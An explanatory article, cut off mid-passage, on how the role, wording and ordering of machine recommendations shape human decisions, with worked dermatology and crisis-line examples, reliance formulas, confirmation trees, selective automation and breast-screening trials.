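# How interaction design and choice architecture shape decisions made with machine recommendations

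## From a machine's recommendation to a person's decision

In many medical, judicial and commercial decisions, a computer program produces a score, a flag or a proposed action, and a person then decides what to do with it. Developers usually report how often the program is right, but how often the final decision is right also depends on the program's role, the wording of its output, the order in which the person sees information, what happens if the person does nothing, and where the person works. Research on these influences began with pilots and other operators of automated equipment and has since borrowed heavily from behavioural economics.

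Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, reviewed 24 recent works and concluded that gains from AI depend strongly on how people see its outputs, explanations and uncertainties, as well as on the model's accuracy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly warned that adding a person to an automated decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

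### One lesion on a screen

A dermatologist looking at a photograph of a skin lesion has to decide whether it needs a biopsy. She sets a slider between benign and malignant, on the benign side. The program then displays its own classification, malignant, and she may move the slider or leave it where it is. Researchers published an experiment of this kind in 2022, with a classifier that was right on 83% of the images. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed its data, along with other data, in *Beyond AI advice*.

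The word "malignant" on her screen is a *machine recommendation*, any output of an automated system that a person should take into account in a decision. Everything around the word makes up the *arrangement*. Here the program advises and she decides, she answers before it does, her answer stands unless she changes it, and she is doing a research task instead of working in a clinic with a full waiting room.

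Such a setting is called *choice architecture* when someone shapes it on purpose without removing options or changing incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in 2008. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which automatic enrolment in American retirement plans raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%, though they could still opt out. A clinic rule that forbade dermatologists to overrule the program would be part of the arrangement but not choice architecture, because it would remove an option.

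The program might have displayed "biopsy this lesion" instead, which would be a *prescriptive recommendation* because it names the action to take. "Malignant" is a *descriptive flag*, which states a finding and leaves the action to her. The program might also have shown a percentage, such as a 70% chance of malignancy, which may or may not be calibrated. It is a *calibrated probability* if about 70 of every 100 lesions that receive that figure turn out to be malignant.

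The experiment has a *judge-first order* because she commits to an answer before she sees the program's. Researchers often call the wider set-up, in which a person judges with help from an adviser (here a machine), a judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of such decisions and found that 20 had people decide in successive steps, while four showed them the advice as they worked (at least two studies did both). A clinic could also keep the easy cases away from her through *selective automation*, in which the program clears every lesion for which its score is close to certainty and sends her the rest.

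Suppose the lesion is malignant and she leaves the slider on benign. She has rejected a correct recommendation, which is *under-reliance*. If the lesion is benign and she moves the slider to malignant, she has followed a wrong recommendation, which is *over-reliance*. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to a 1997 paper in which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the two failures disuse and misuse. One possible cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, a tendency to favour an automated suggestion and discount whatever contradicts it. A careful person without this tendency will still follow some wrong recommendations, so a single instance of over-reliance does not prove bias.

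It also doesn't prove that the person trusts the system too much. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and one can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may have a low opinion of a system and have to rely on it anyway.

If the dermatologist had settled on malignant before the program displayed the same word, an observer could learn nothing about the program's influence from her agreement. For this reason Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance only over cases in which the person's own answer differs from the machine's. The two rates of *uptake* are also limited to these cases. Among people who disagree with the machine, u is how often they switch to its answer when it is right, and w is how often they switch when it is wrong. A good arrangement has a high u and a low w. Both are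 easy to measure in the judge-first order, which records the person's first answer. Without that record, an evaluator has to estimate them by comparison with people who saw no advice.

### How accurate is a person with advice?

Given u and w, we can find the advised person's accuracy by counting cases. Let p_H be the person's accuracy alone and p_M the machine's. Suppose the dermatologist (p_H = 0.70) and the machine (p_M = 0.80) judge the same 1,000 lesions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 560 lesions, both are wrong on 60, only the dermatologist is right on 140, and only the machine is right on 240.

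Only the last two groups leave her anything to decide. She keeps a right answer whenever she rejects wrong advice, and gains one whenever she accepts right advice. Berger and colleagues write the share of right final answers as:

A = p_H·p_M + p_H(1 − p_M)(1 − w) + (1 − p_H)·p_M·u

The formula assumes that the person and the machine err independently, that nobody switches when the two agree, that the question has two possible answers, and that u and w stay the same from case to case.

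The same paper reports that, across ten datasets, people took contradicting advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. With u = 0.34 and w = 0.20, the formula gives the dermatologist 560 + 112 + 82 right answers in 1,000, or 0.754. That is better than the 0.70 she managed alone but worse than the 0.80 the machine would have scored without her.

| Change | p_M | u | w | Accuracy with advice |
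|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.754 |
| More accurate machine | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.778 |
| Higher uptake of right advice | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.816 |
| Higher uptake of right and wrong advice | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.788 |

Raising the machine's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 might take a development team a long time, and it would raise the person's accuracy only from 0.754 to 0.778, because a better recommendation changes the outcome only if she disagrees with it and then gives way. If the machine stayed at 0.80 and u, the rate at which she switches to its answer when it is right and she is wrong, rose to 0.60, she would reach 0.816 and beat the machine for the first time. Perhaps no real arrangement could raise u that far without also raising w, the rate at which she switches when the machine is wrong and she is right. But even if w doubled to 0.40, she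 would score 0.788, one point more than with the better machine.

A rearrangement of the formula shows why she can afford the extra mistakes:

A = p_H + (1 − p_H)·p_M·u − p_H(1 − p_M)·w

In the example this comes to 0.70 + 0.24u − 0.14w. A one-point rise in u adds more than a one-point rise in w subtracts, because cases where the machine is right and she is wrong are more common than cases where the machine is wrong and she is right. The reverse is true when the person is more accurate than the machine. For an expert with p_H = 0.90 and the same machine, the weights are 0.08 on u and 0.18 on w, so an arrangement that makes her switch more readily in all cases will probably do harm.

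The comparison holds u and w fixed while the machine improves, whereas people who notice that a machine has become better may well start to follow it more. It also doesn't show how to get from 0.34 to 0.60. It does show designers that, at the starting values, adding ten points to either machine accuracy or u raises final accuracy by about 2.4 points.

The score of the machine alone is the harder one for any arrangement to beat. Guo and colleagues use the better of the person alone and the machine alone as their baseline, and call performance complementary only when it exceeds that baseline. Better machines make it harder for the person to add anything. With w at 0.20, the dermatologist needs a u above 0.53 to beat a machine that scores 0.80, and above 0.79 to beat one that scores 0.90.

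Guo and colleagues also object to the usual meaning of over-reliance. In the example, the machine is right in 240 of the 380 disagreements, or 63%. A dermatologist who could not tell good advice from bad should therefore side with the machine every time. She would score 0.80, the best she could do, but she would follow 140 wrong recommendations, and the usual definition counts each of these as over-reliance. Experimenters also sometimes see a team score below the machine, infer that people rely on it too little, and then trace most of the loss to wrong advice that people accepted. Guo and colleagues propose comparing how often a person sides with the machine with how often a rational person would do so on the same information. The dermatologist in the example sides with it in about 29% of disagreements. A person who could never tell which answer was right should do so in all of them, and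 a person who could always tell should do so in 63%.

That is a sound objection to calling every case where a person follows a wrong recommendation a lapse of judgment. The usual definition, which counts these cases, is still useful because anyone who learns the true answers can apply it, while calculating the rational rate requires estimating what the person could have known. But designers should not aim for a count of zero.

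The formula's weakest assumption is that people and the machine make errors independently. A blurred photograph is hard for a dermatologist and probably hard for a classifier too. In the data behind u and w, the machine was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with people and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. So people were right on about 73% of the cases the machine got right and about 57% of those it got wrong. If the errors were independent, the two figures would be equal. Some of the gap may come from pooling easy tasks with hard ones, but its direction is what one would expect if the same cases tend to be hard for both.

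When the person and the machine err on the same lesions, both groups of disagreements shrink. Moving 30 of the 1,000 lesions out of each group, roughly the size of the departure in those data, lowers the starting figure from 0.754 to 0.749 and the figure for u = 0.60 from 0.816 to 0.804. So the drop is small for people who seldom take advice and larger for people who use it well. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, found a similar limit in a scheme where a second person settles disagreements between a first person and a machine. When all the parties tended to err on the same cases, the scheme could no longer beat both the machine and a majority vote of three people.

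### Equal accuracy, different errors

The quantity A gives all mistakes equal weight, although a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy have different consequences. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, separates how well people tell the two cases apart from how readily they say yes. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of malignant lesions that a person calls malignant, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of benign lesions that the person calls malignant.

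Imagine that every lesion leaves an impression of how suspicious it looks. The impressions from benign lesions form one bell curve and those from malignant lesions form another, further along the scale and overlapping the first. The person draws a line somewhere and says "malignant" to everything beyond it. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two peaks, and the *threshold* is the position of the line, which the theory measures from the midpoint between them:

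d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a rate into standard-deviation units on a bell curve. A rate of 0.50 becomes 0, a rate of 0.84 becomes about +1, and a rate of 0.16 becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell the two kinds of lesion apart at all. A positive c means that the person demands a lot of evidence before saying yes, and a negative c means that less will do. (Doctors usually mean the hit rate when they speak of sensitivity. In signal detection theory the word covers both rates.)

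Suppose two groups of dermatologists each see 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions. The first group catches 70 of the malignant ones and raises 20 false alarms, and the second catches 80 and raises 30. Both groups are right on 150 of the 200 lesions, or 75%. Z(0.70) is 0.52, Z(0.20) is −0.84, Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.37 in each group. Their thresholds differ, with c at +0.16 in the first group and −0.16 in the second. The second group finds ten more cancers and orders ten more needless biopsies.

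Which group is better depends on how the harm of a missed cancer compares with that of an unnecessary procedure. The groups are equally accurate only when the two kinds of lesion are equally common. Even then, comparing them on accuracy alone would miss a difference that matters to patients.

Changing the arrangement can produce this kind of hidden difference. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked without help, and others saw advice that was right 70% of the time. People who saw a plain recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower than those without help, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. However, the unaided group was strongly conservative, so the recommendation moved people towards a neutral threshold. Whether that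 is better or worse depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The result does show that an evaluation has to report H and F separately.

The same two measures describe how a person handles advice. A right recommendation takes the place of the malignant lesion, a wrong one takes the place of the benign lesion, and "yes" means taking the advice, so u is the hit rate and w is the false-alarm rate. The dermatologist's rates of 0.34 and 0.20 give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of +0.63. She is poor at telling the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, and she is reluctant to switch in either case.

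Her high threshold for taking advice and her weak discrimination between right and wrong advice are separate faults that call for different remedies. If an arrangement lowered her threshold to zero and left her discrimination unchanged, she would accept 58.5% of right advice and 41.5% of wrong advice. Her accuracy would rise from 0.754 to 0.782, slightly more than the machine with 0.90 accuracy gave her. Accepting 60% of right advice (u = 0.60) while still accepting only 20% of wrong advice (w = 0.20) is much harder, because d′ would have to rise to about 1.1, more than twice its present value.

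Lowering the threshold also helps only up to a point. With d′ at 0.43, her best score is 0.804, which she reaches by accepting about 93% of right advice and 85% of wrong advice. She is then agreeing with the machine almost every time, and it would have scored 0.80 without her. To score much higher, she has to get better at recognising when the machine is wrong.

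## Choosing the machine's role in the decision

A designer can give the machine a different role so that the result depends less on how well the dermatologist spots the machine's mistakes.

### Six roles

In the lesion experiment, the program is an *adviser*, and the dermatologist makes the final decision. The same program could serve as an *independent second opinion*. It would classify the photograph without showing her the result, she would record her own classification, and the clinic would compare the two. The clinic would need a rule for disagreements, such as asking a colleague to look.

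A *filter* scores all of the day's photographs before anyone has seen them. The scores determine which photographs staff look at first or how many people look at each, but someone still looks at every one. A *checker* works after the dermatologist has decided. It interrupts her only when her answer conflicts with a strong signal, for example when she has marked a lesion as benign and the program scores it at 95% for malignancy. A checker that challenges only "benign" answers can catch missed cancers but cannot prevent needless biopsies.

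Selective automation goes further than a filter, because nobody looks at the lesions the program clears. A *sole decider* classifies every lesion, while people set its cut-offs, check samples of its work and handle complaints.

The table is a rough guide to when each role fits and the signs of failure a clinic would find in its own records. Many real arrangements combine two or three roles.

| Role | Fits when | How failure shows |
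|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The person is the stronger judge, or has information that the machine lacks | Advised people score below the machine alone, or u and w are almost equal |
| Independent second opinion | Person and machine are about equally accurate and err on different cases | The person who settles disagreements sides with the machine as often when it is wrong as when it is right |
| Filter | Positive cases are rare and staff time is short | Cases with low scores turn out to be positive after a hurried look |
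| Checker | One kind of error is much worse than the other | People dismiss nearly every alert, or take less care because they expect an alert |
| Selective automation | Probabilities are calibrated, and people do worse than the machine where it is confident | Audited samples of automated cases contain more errors than the probabilities imply |
| Sole decider | The machine does better in every group of cases that anyone can identify, and mistakes are easy to reverse | Accuracy falls and nobody notices until outcomes or complaints arrive |

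### The record of the adviser

Researchers have studied the machine as an adviser far more than in its other roles. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's output.

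They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, so that experiments with different scales could be averaged together. The combinations of person and machine did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A manager who cared only about measured performance would, on average, have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

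The average combines two opposite results. The combination of person and machine beat both when people were better than the machine (g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with the work of one research group, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate machines on different tasks. In telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, people alone were 55% accurate, the machine was 73% accurate, and people with the machine's advice were 69% accurate. On bird photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the machine was 73% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate.

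Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust advice about it. But part of the difference probably comes from the weights on u and w, which favour taking advice when the machine performs better than the person.

The effect also varied with the kind of task: g was −0.27 for decisions among a fixed set of options and +0.19 for tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image. The difference was significant, although the researchers could not distinguish the +0.19 from zero. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving people and machine separate parts. Their average was +0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is so wide that the result gives a designer almost no guidance.

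Those experiments mostly predate capable generative models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review by the same researchers, covers only generative AI. Its October 2026 run pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of the better of people or AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on 171 results from 54 experiments, because few researchers measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may differ in other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and a checking agent built on another company's model agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include.

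One limitation of these averages is that participants seldom had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most had left out features such as telling participants whether their answers were right. When participants got this feedback, explanations of the machine's advice were associated with gains over the better of the person or the machine alone. Without it, explanations were associated with losses. This correlation across experiments doesn't prove that feedback caused the gains, but it suggests that the adviser role has more potential where people soon learn the true answer. Dermatologists, for example, learn it from biopsies, but only for the lesions they decided to biopsy.

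### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger and colleagues avoid the problem of judging advice by not giving any. Their *hybrid confirmation tree* uses the machine as an independent second opinion, in three steps:

1. A person and the machine each classify the case, and the person does not see the machine's answer.
2. If the two answers agree, that answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person classifies the case, also without advice, and this answer is final.

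Take the same 1,000 lesions, with dermatologists at 0.70 and the machine at 0.80. The clinic accepts the 560 answers that the first dermatologist and the machine both get right. Her colleague, who is also right 70% of the time, rescues 98 of the 140 that only the first dermatologist gets right, and confirms 168 of the 240 that only the machine gets right. The total is 826. If all the errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is:

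A = p_H(2p_M + p_H − 2p_H·p_M)

If dermatologists have an accuracy of 0.70 and the machine 0.80, having a colleague settle disagreements between the first dermatologist and the machine gives an accuracy of 0.826, compared with 0.754 for a dermatologist with advice and 0.80 for the machine alone. The two disagree in 38% of cases, so the clinic pays for an average of 1.38 human judgments per lesion. A majority vote among dermatologists, with a third called in only when the first two disagree, would take an average of 2.42 judgments and have an accuracy of 0.784.

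We can see where the gain comes from by treating the colleague as someone who decides whether to side with the machine. She is right 70% of the time, so she sides with it in 70% of the disagreements where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. The tree therefore works like advice with u = 0.70 and w = 0.30, compared with 0.34 and 0.20 for the dermatologist who received advice.

The tree overrules the machine only when two people independently reach the opposite answer, so it beats the machine only if two people who agree are right more often than the machine. Two dermatologists with an accuracy of 0.70 who agree are right about 84.5% of the time (0.49 out of 0.49 + 0.09), so once p_M passes 0.845 the machine does better alone. With a machine at 0.90, the tree scores 0.868. The threshold rises with the people's accuracy, from about 0.69 when each person's accuracy is 0.60 to about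 0.94 when it is 0.80.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on real judgments from the ten datasets behind those uptake rates, which hold 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying lesions found during colonoscopy, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without advice, put the machine's answer between the two judgments, and counted how often the tree reached the right answer. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had received the machine's advice.

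The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a tiebreaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

But the gain came entirely from cases where the machine was right, in which the tree beat advice by 10.4 points. Where the machine was wrong, the tree did 11.89 points worse than advice and 17.19 points worse than people with no machine at all. The tree did better than advice overall because the machine was right 77% of the time. If those differences held elsewhere, advice would do better than the tree when the machine was right less than about 53% of the time.

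When the machine was right in a disagreement, tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time, about as often as the theory predicts. When it was wrong, they still sided with it 53% of the time, far more often than people of their accuracy should have, probably because humans and machines tend to make some of the same errors. These rates give a d′ of about 0.48, only slightly above the 0.43 for people who received advice, but the threshold falls from +0.63 to about −0.31. Put into the formula for advice, with the dermatologist's accuracy at 0.70 and the machine's at 0.80, the rates give an accuracy of 0.796, a gain of 4.2 points. On these pooled figures, the tree therefore improves accuracy mostly by giving the machine's answers more weight, and only slightly by helping to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

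This explains why the machine alone is hard to beat. In a companion paper, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with a majority vote among three people on six datasets. The tree beat the vote on all six by 2.3 to 10.4 points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it scored below the machine alone every time. In those six cases, a team that cared only about accuracy and could legally and safely use the machine alone would have no reason to build the tree.

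A team building such a tree also has to choose who breaks ties. When the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third of participants, the tree beat advice by 17 points for the weakest first judges and by 5.6 points for the strongest. When the tiebreaker came from the weakest third, the tree did slightly worse than advice, whoever went first. Since most cases don't need a tiebreak, a hospital could have a junior doctor judge first and a senior one settle disagreements. The tree also fails where nobody is good at the task. In the hotel-review dataset, people alone were right 51% of the time, so tiebreaks were close to random, and the tree did worse than three forms of advice that came with an explanation or a statement of the machine's accuracy.

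The designer also chooses the machine's cut-off for labeling a lesion malignant. If the machine labels almost every lesion malignant, a lesion counts as benign only when both people say so, and the clinic misses fewer cancers but does more biopsies. If the machine labels almost nothing malignant, both people have to say "malignant" before anyone operates. The designer can therefore set the balance between misses and false alarms without retraining the staff.

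These results all come from recombining judgments that people had already made, so they don't show how a tree performs in use. The people in the datasets did not know that they were breaking ties. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the machine had disagreed, and might take more care or try to guess which of them had said what. A first judge who knew that somebody would catch her errors might take less care. I expect the direction of the result to hold, because it depends on how rarely advised people change their minds, but the 4.45 points could easily shrink or grow.

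### Automating only some cases

The tree requires a person to look at every case. Selective automation saves that labour, but the designer must decide which cases to hand to the machine. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reduces that choice to a single curve.

Suppose the machine gives each statement a calibrated probability x of being true. If it decided alone, it would pick the more likely answer and be right with probability max(x, 1−x), which is 0.80 for a statement at 0.80 and 0.70 for one at 0.30. V(x) is how often people correctly classify statements with probability x when they see x and can use whatever else they know. The rule is to automate wherever V(x) is below max(x, 1−x) and send the rest to people.

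A perfectly rational person would never fall below max(x, 1−x), because she could always copy the machine. Wherever V(x) is below that line, people do worse with advice than they would by following it, and the designer doesn't have to know why.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve in July 2024, when 1,501 online participants each checked 30 factual statements. For each statement, participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, then a leading model, which had no internet access. They could search the web themselves and earned more for correct answers. Their overall accuracy was 73.5%, almost the same as the 73.3% the model would have scored alone, but people did better when the model was uncertain and slightly worse when it was more confident. When the model's probability was 0.50, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. At 0.24, people were right 73% of the time,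 compared with 76% for the model alone, and at 0.81 the figures were 79% and 81%. The lines crossed at 0.33 and 0.69, so under the rule people judge the statements between those values and the others are automated.

People fell below the line mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the model's probability would have added 0.1. Professionals may behave differently, since an earlier study led by Agarwal found that radiologists neglected the machine but were not overconfident. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain than when it was uncertain, though this reduced their accuracy only slightly.

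The method makes one large assumption, that accuracy depends only on the probability people see and not on which cases the designer chooses to send them. In September 2024, the researchers tested this by using the first experiment to predict the results of five policies and then running all five.

| Policy | Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
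| Full disclosure with automation | Model outside 0.33–0.69, people inside | The model's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| No disclosure with automation | Model outside 0.40–0.67, people inside | Only the average for the cases they receive | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Full disclosure | People | The model's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Three-level signal | People | One of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
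| No disclosure | People | Only the share of true statements overall | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for the policy without disclosure, where people did better than predicted, probably because statements the model is confident about are also easier for people. So the assumption does not hold exactly, but the errors were too small to change the ranking that matters to a designer.

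Automating part of the work scored 2.6 points higher than having people decide everything with advice, and 1.6 points higher than leaving everything to the model. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. The information people saw on the cases left to them made almost no difference. Showing the model's probability on those cases added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The model was undecided on those cases, so its probability gave people little information.

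For this task, most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the machine, and very little came from having both work on the same case. The researchers also calculated that an ideal statistical rule for combining each person's stated probability with the model's would reach 75.3%, which leaves hardly any room to improve on 74.9%.

The tree might still do better, since it draws on two people. A tree using the same model and participants, who were 68.9% accurate without the model's probability, would score about 79% if errors were independent. The true score would be lower, because people tend to get the same statements wrong. The tree would also take about 1.41 human judgments per statement, while the selective policy sent only about 45% of statements to a person. A designer with plenty of skilled staff might choose the tree for its extra accuracy, but one with a backlog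 probably wouldn't.

To use the method, a team needs past cases with known answers, first to calibrate the machine and then to estimate V. It has to recalibrate when the mix of cases changes. The curve also depends on whose decisions were measured, in this case members of the public checking politically neutral statements, so a hospital would have to draw its own curve with its own doctors.

### Two screening programmes

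The largest field tests of these roles have been in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists independently read every mammogram, so scarce experts spend many hours on images that are nearly all normal.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI arm, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. The program was therefore a filter that set the number of readers and then an adviser to them, but it cleared no mammogram by itself.

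Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that radiologists in the AI arm found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other arm, with 44% fewer readings. False alarm rates were similar, at 1.5% and 1.4%. A higher detection rate can mislead, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A better test is the rate of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. In *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the other. This showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by the trial's criterion, but did not establish that it was better on this measure. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at the same specificity of 98.5%, so the radiologists in the AI arm were better at telling images with cancer from those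 without, rather than merely using a lower threshold.

The German PRAIM study used the same kind of technology differently. Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read each examination, but the program labelled some mammograms as normal before they reported on them. If a radiologist marked an image as normal that the program had scored as highly suspicious, the program raised an alert and showed the suspicious region. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without, and they called women back for more tests at similar rates.

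PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI about cause and effect. Its radiologists chose whether to use the program for each examination, and although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such adjustments can miss some. MASAI can't show a designer how much of the gain came from the filter and how much from the advice, because the AI arm changed both the number of readers and what they saw. Neither study compared its arrangement with a confirmation tree or with letting the program clear the safest images on its own.

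Even so, the two studies are the best reason to doubt that the laboratory averages apply everywhere. In both, trained professionals with a well-chosen division of labour did better than similar professionals without it. Neither study shows whether the combination beats the machine alone, which is the question Vaccaro and colleagues ask.

### When the machine is better than the people

One view is that machines keep improving, and once a machine is accurate enough, giving people any say in the decision only reduces accuracy. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine *In-Mind*, borrows the German verb *verschlimmbessern*, to make something worse by trying to improve it. It lists several reasons why people overrule good advice: they underestimate the machine, trust human judgment more, and want to contribute something, especially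 if they bear the responsibility.

Agarwal and colleagues quantify the argument by keeping their V curve from 2024 and replacing GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, with web access. They used 5,000 of the statements and no new participants, so the results are predictions.

| Model | Model alone | People decide everything, with advice | Selective automation | Share sent to people |
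|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

The better model still leaves about one statement in seven to people, but they add only about 0.4 points, because most of those statements lie near the edges of the range where people do better than the model, and their advantage there is small. Accuracy alone is therefore a weak reason to involve people here, and it may be weaker still, because the researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that in 12 the official answer was itself wrong or ambiguous. However, the curve describes members of the public. Specialists with knowledge that the model lacks might keep a larger share of the statements and add more accuracy.

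But the table also shows that the choice of role still matters with better machines. With GPT-4o, people who decided every case with the model's advice did slightly better than the model alone, but with Sol they did 3.4 points worse. A poor choice of role therefore does more damage with the better machine, and an organisation that upgrades its model but leaves people in charge of every case may lose much of the benefit. Organisations have to work out the range to automate again with each new model.

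The other reply is about accountability. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert can answer for a decision legally and ethically, which an algorithm cannot, and some laws require human oversight however accurate the algorithm is. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but some roles provide more accountability than others. Under selective automation, nobody judges the automated cases, so responsibility has to fall on whoever sets the cut-offs and audits the results. When the machine is an adviser, a person signs off every decision but may have done little more than agree with the machine. The tree gives the firmest guarantee of human judgement, because at least one person has reached every final answer without seeing the machine's.

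That guarantee lowers the score by an amount a designer can calculate in advance. With dermatologists at 0.70 and a machine at 0.90, the tree scores 0.868, 3.2 points less than the machine alone. If the clinic instead let a dermatologist decide with the machine's advice, it would score 0.778 at the uptake rates Berger and colleagues measured, 12.2 points less than the machine alone.

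## Wording the output and the question

Unless the arrangement hides the machine's answer, as the confirmation tree does, the designer has to decide whether to word it as an order, a warning, a number or a list of facts. The designer also has to write the question that follows, which may ask whether the person accepts the output or what the person thinks.

### One call, four wordings

Imagine that a man rings a crisis line about his neighbour, who is shouting and has smashed a window. The operator can send medical help or the police. If the neighbour is violent, paramedics who arrive alone may get hurt. If he is only distressed, the police may do him harm. A program has analysed a summary of the call, and it can display any of these:

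- Call the police.
- Flagged for risk of violence.
- Chance of violence: 30%.
- For: he is shouting and has smashed a window. Against: he has threatened nobody and has no history of violence.

To get from a probability to an action, somebody has to weigh the two possible mistakes. Let c_I be the cost of sending the police to a man who is not violent, and c_II the cost of sending paramedics alone to a man who is. The expected cost is lowest if the operator calls the police whenever the probability of violence is above

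p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p*, the risk above which the operator should call the police, is 0.50, so at a 30% risk she should send paramedics. If endangering the paramedics is four times as bad as the other mistake, p* is 0.20, and at 30% she should call the police. A designer who words the output as "call the police" has already chosen a weighting that the operator cannot see. The same is true of a flag, because its cut-off also depends on how the mistakes are weighted.

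| Wording | What the designer has settled | What the operator still does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Call the police" | The risk, the cut-off and the action | Agrees or overrules | Operators follow wrong recommendations almost as often as right ones |
| "Flagged for risk of violence" | The risk and the cut-off | Chooses the action | Operators ignore correct flags, or call the police at every flag |
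| "Chance of violence: 30%" | The risk | Weighs the two mistakes and chooses | Decisions change abruptly at a figure that nobody officially chose |
| Evidence for and against | Which facts appear | Judges the risk, weighs the mistakes and chooses | Calls take too long, or operators disagree widely about the same call |

### An order against a flag

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested the first two wordings on invented calls of this kind in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Between May and December 2021 they recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university email lists. Each participant read eight call summaries about a man in a mental health emergency and chose whether to call for medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police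 only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it showed that he was Muslim.

One group worked from the summaries alone. The other four also saw output from either a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train the biased version to suggest the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. The unbiased version suggested the police equally often for all demographic groups. Half of the participants who saw model output were given prescriptive recommendations ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and half were given descriptive flags ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured medical help, the first half saw a recommendation for it and the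 second half saw no flag.

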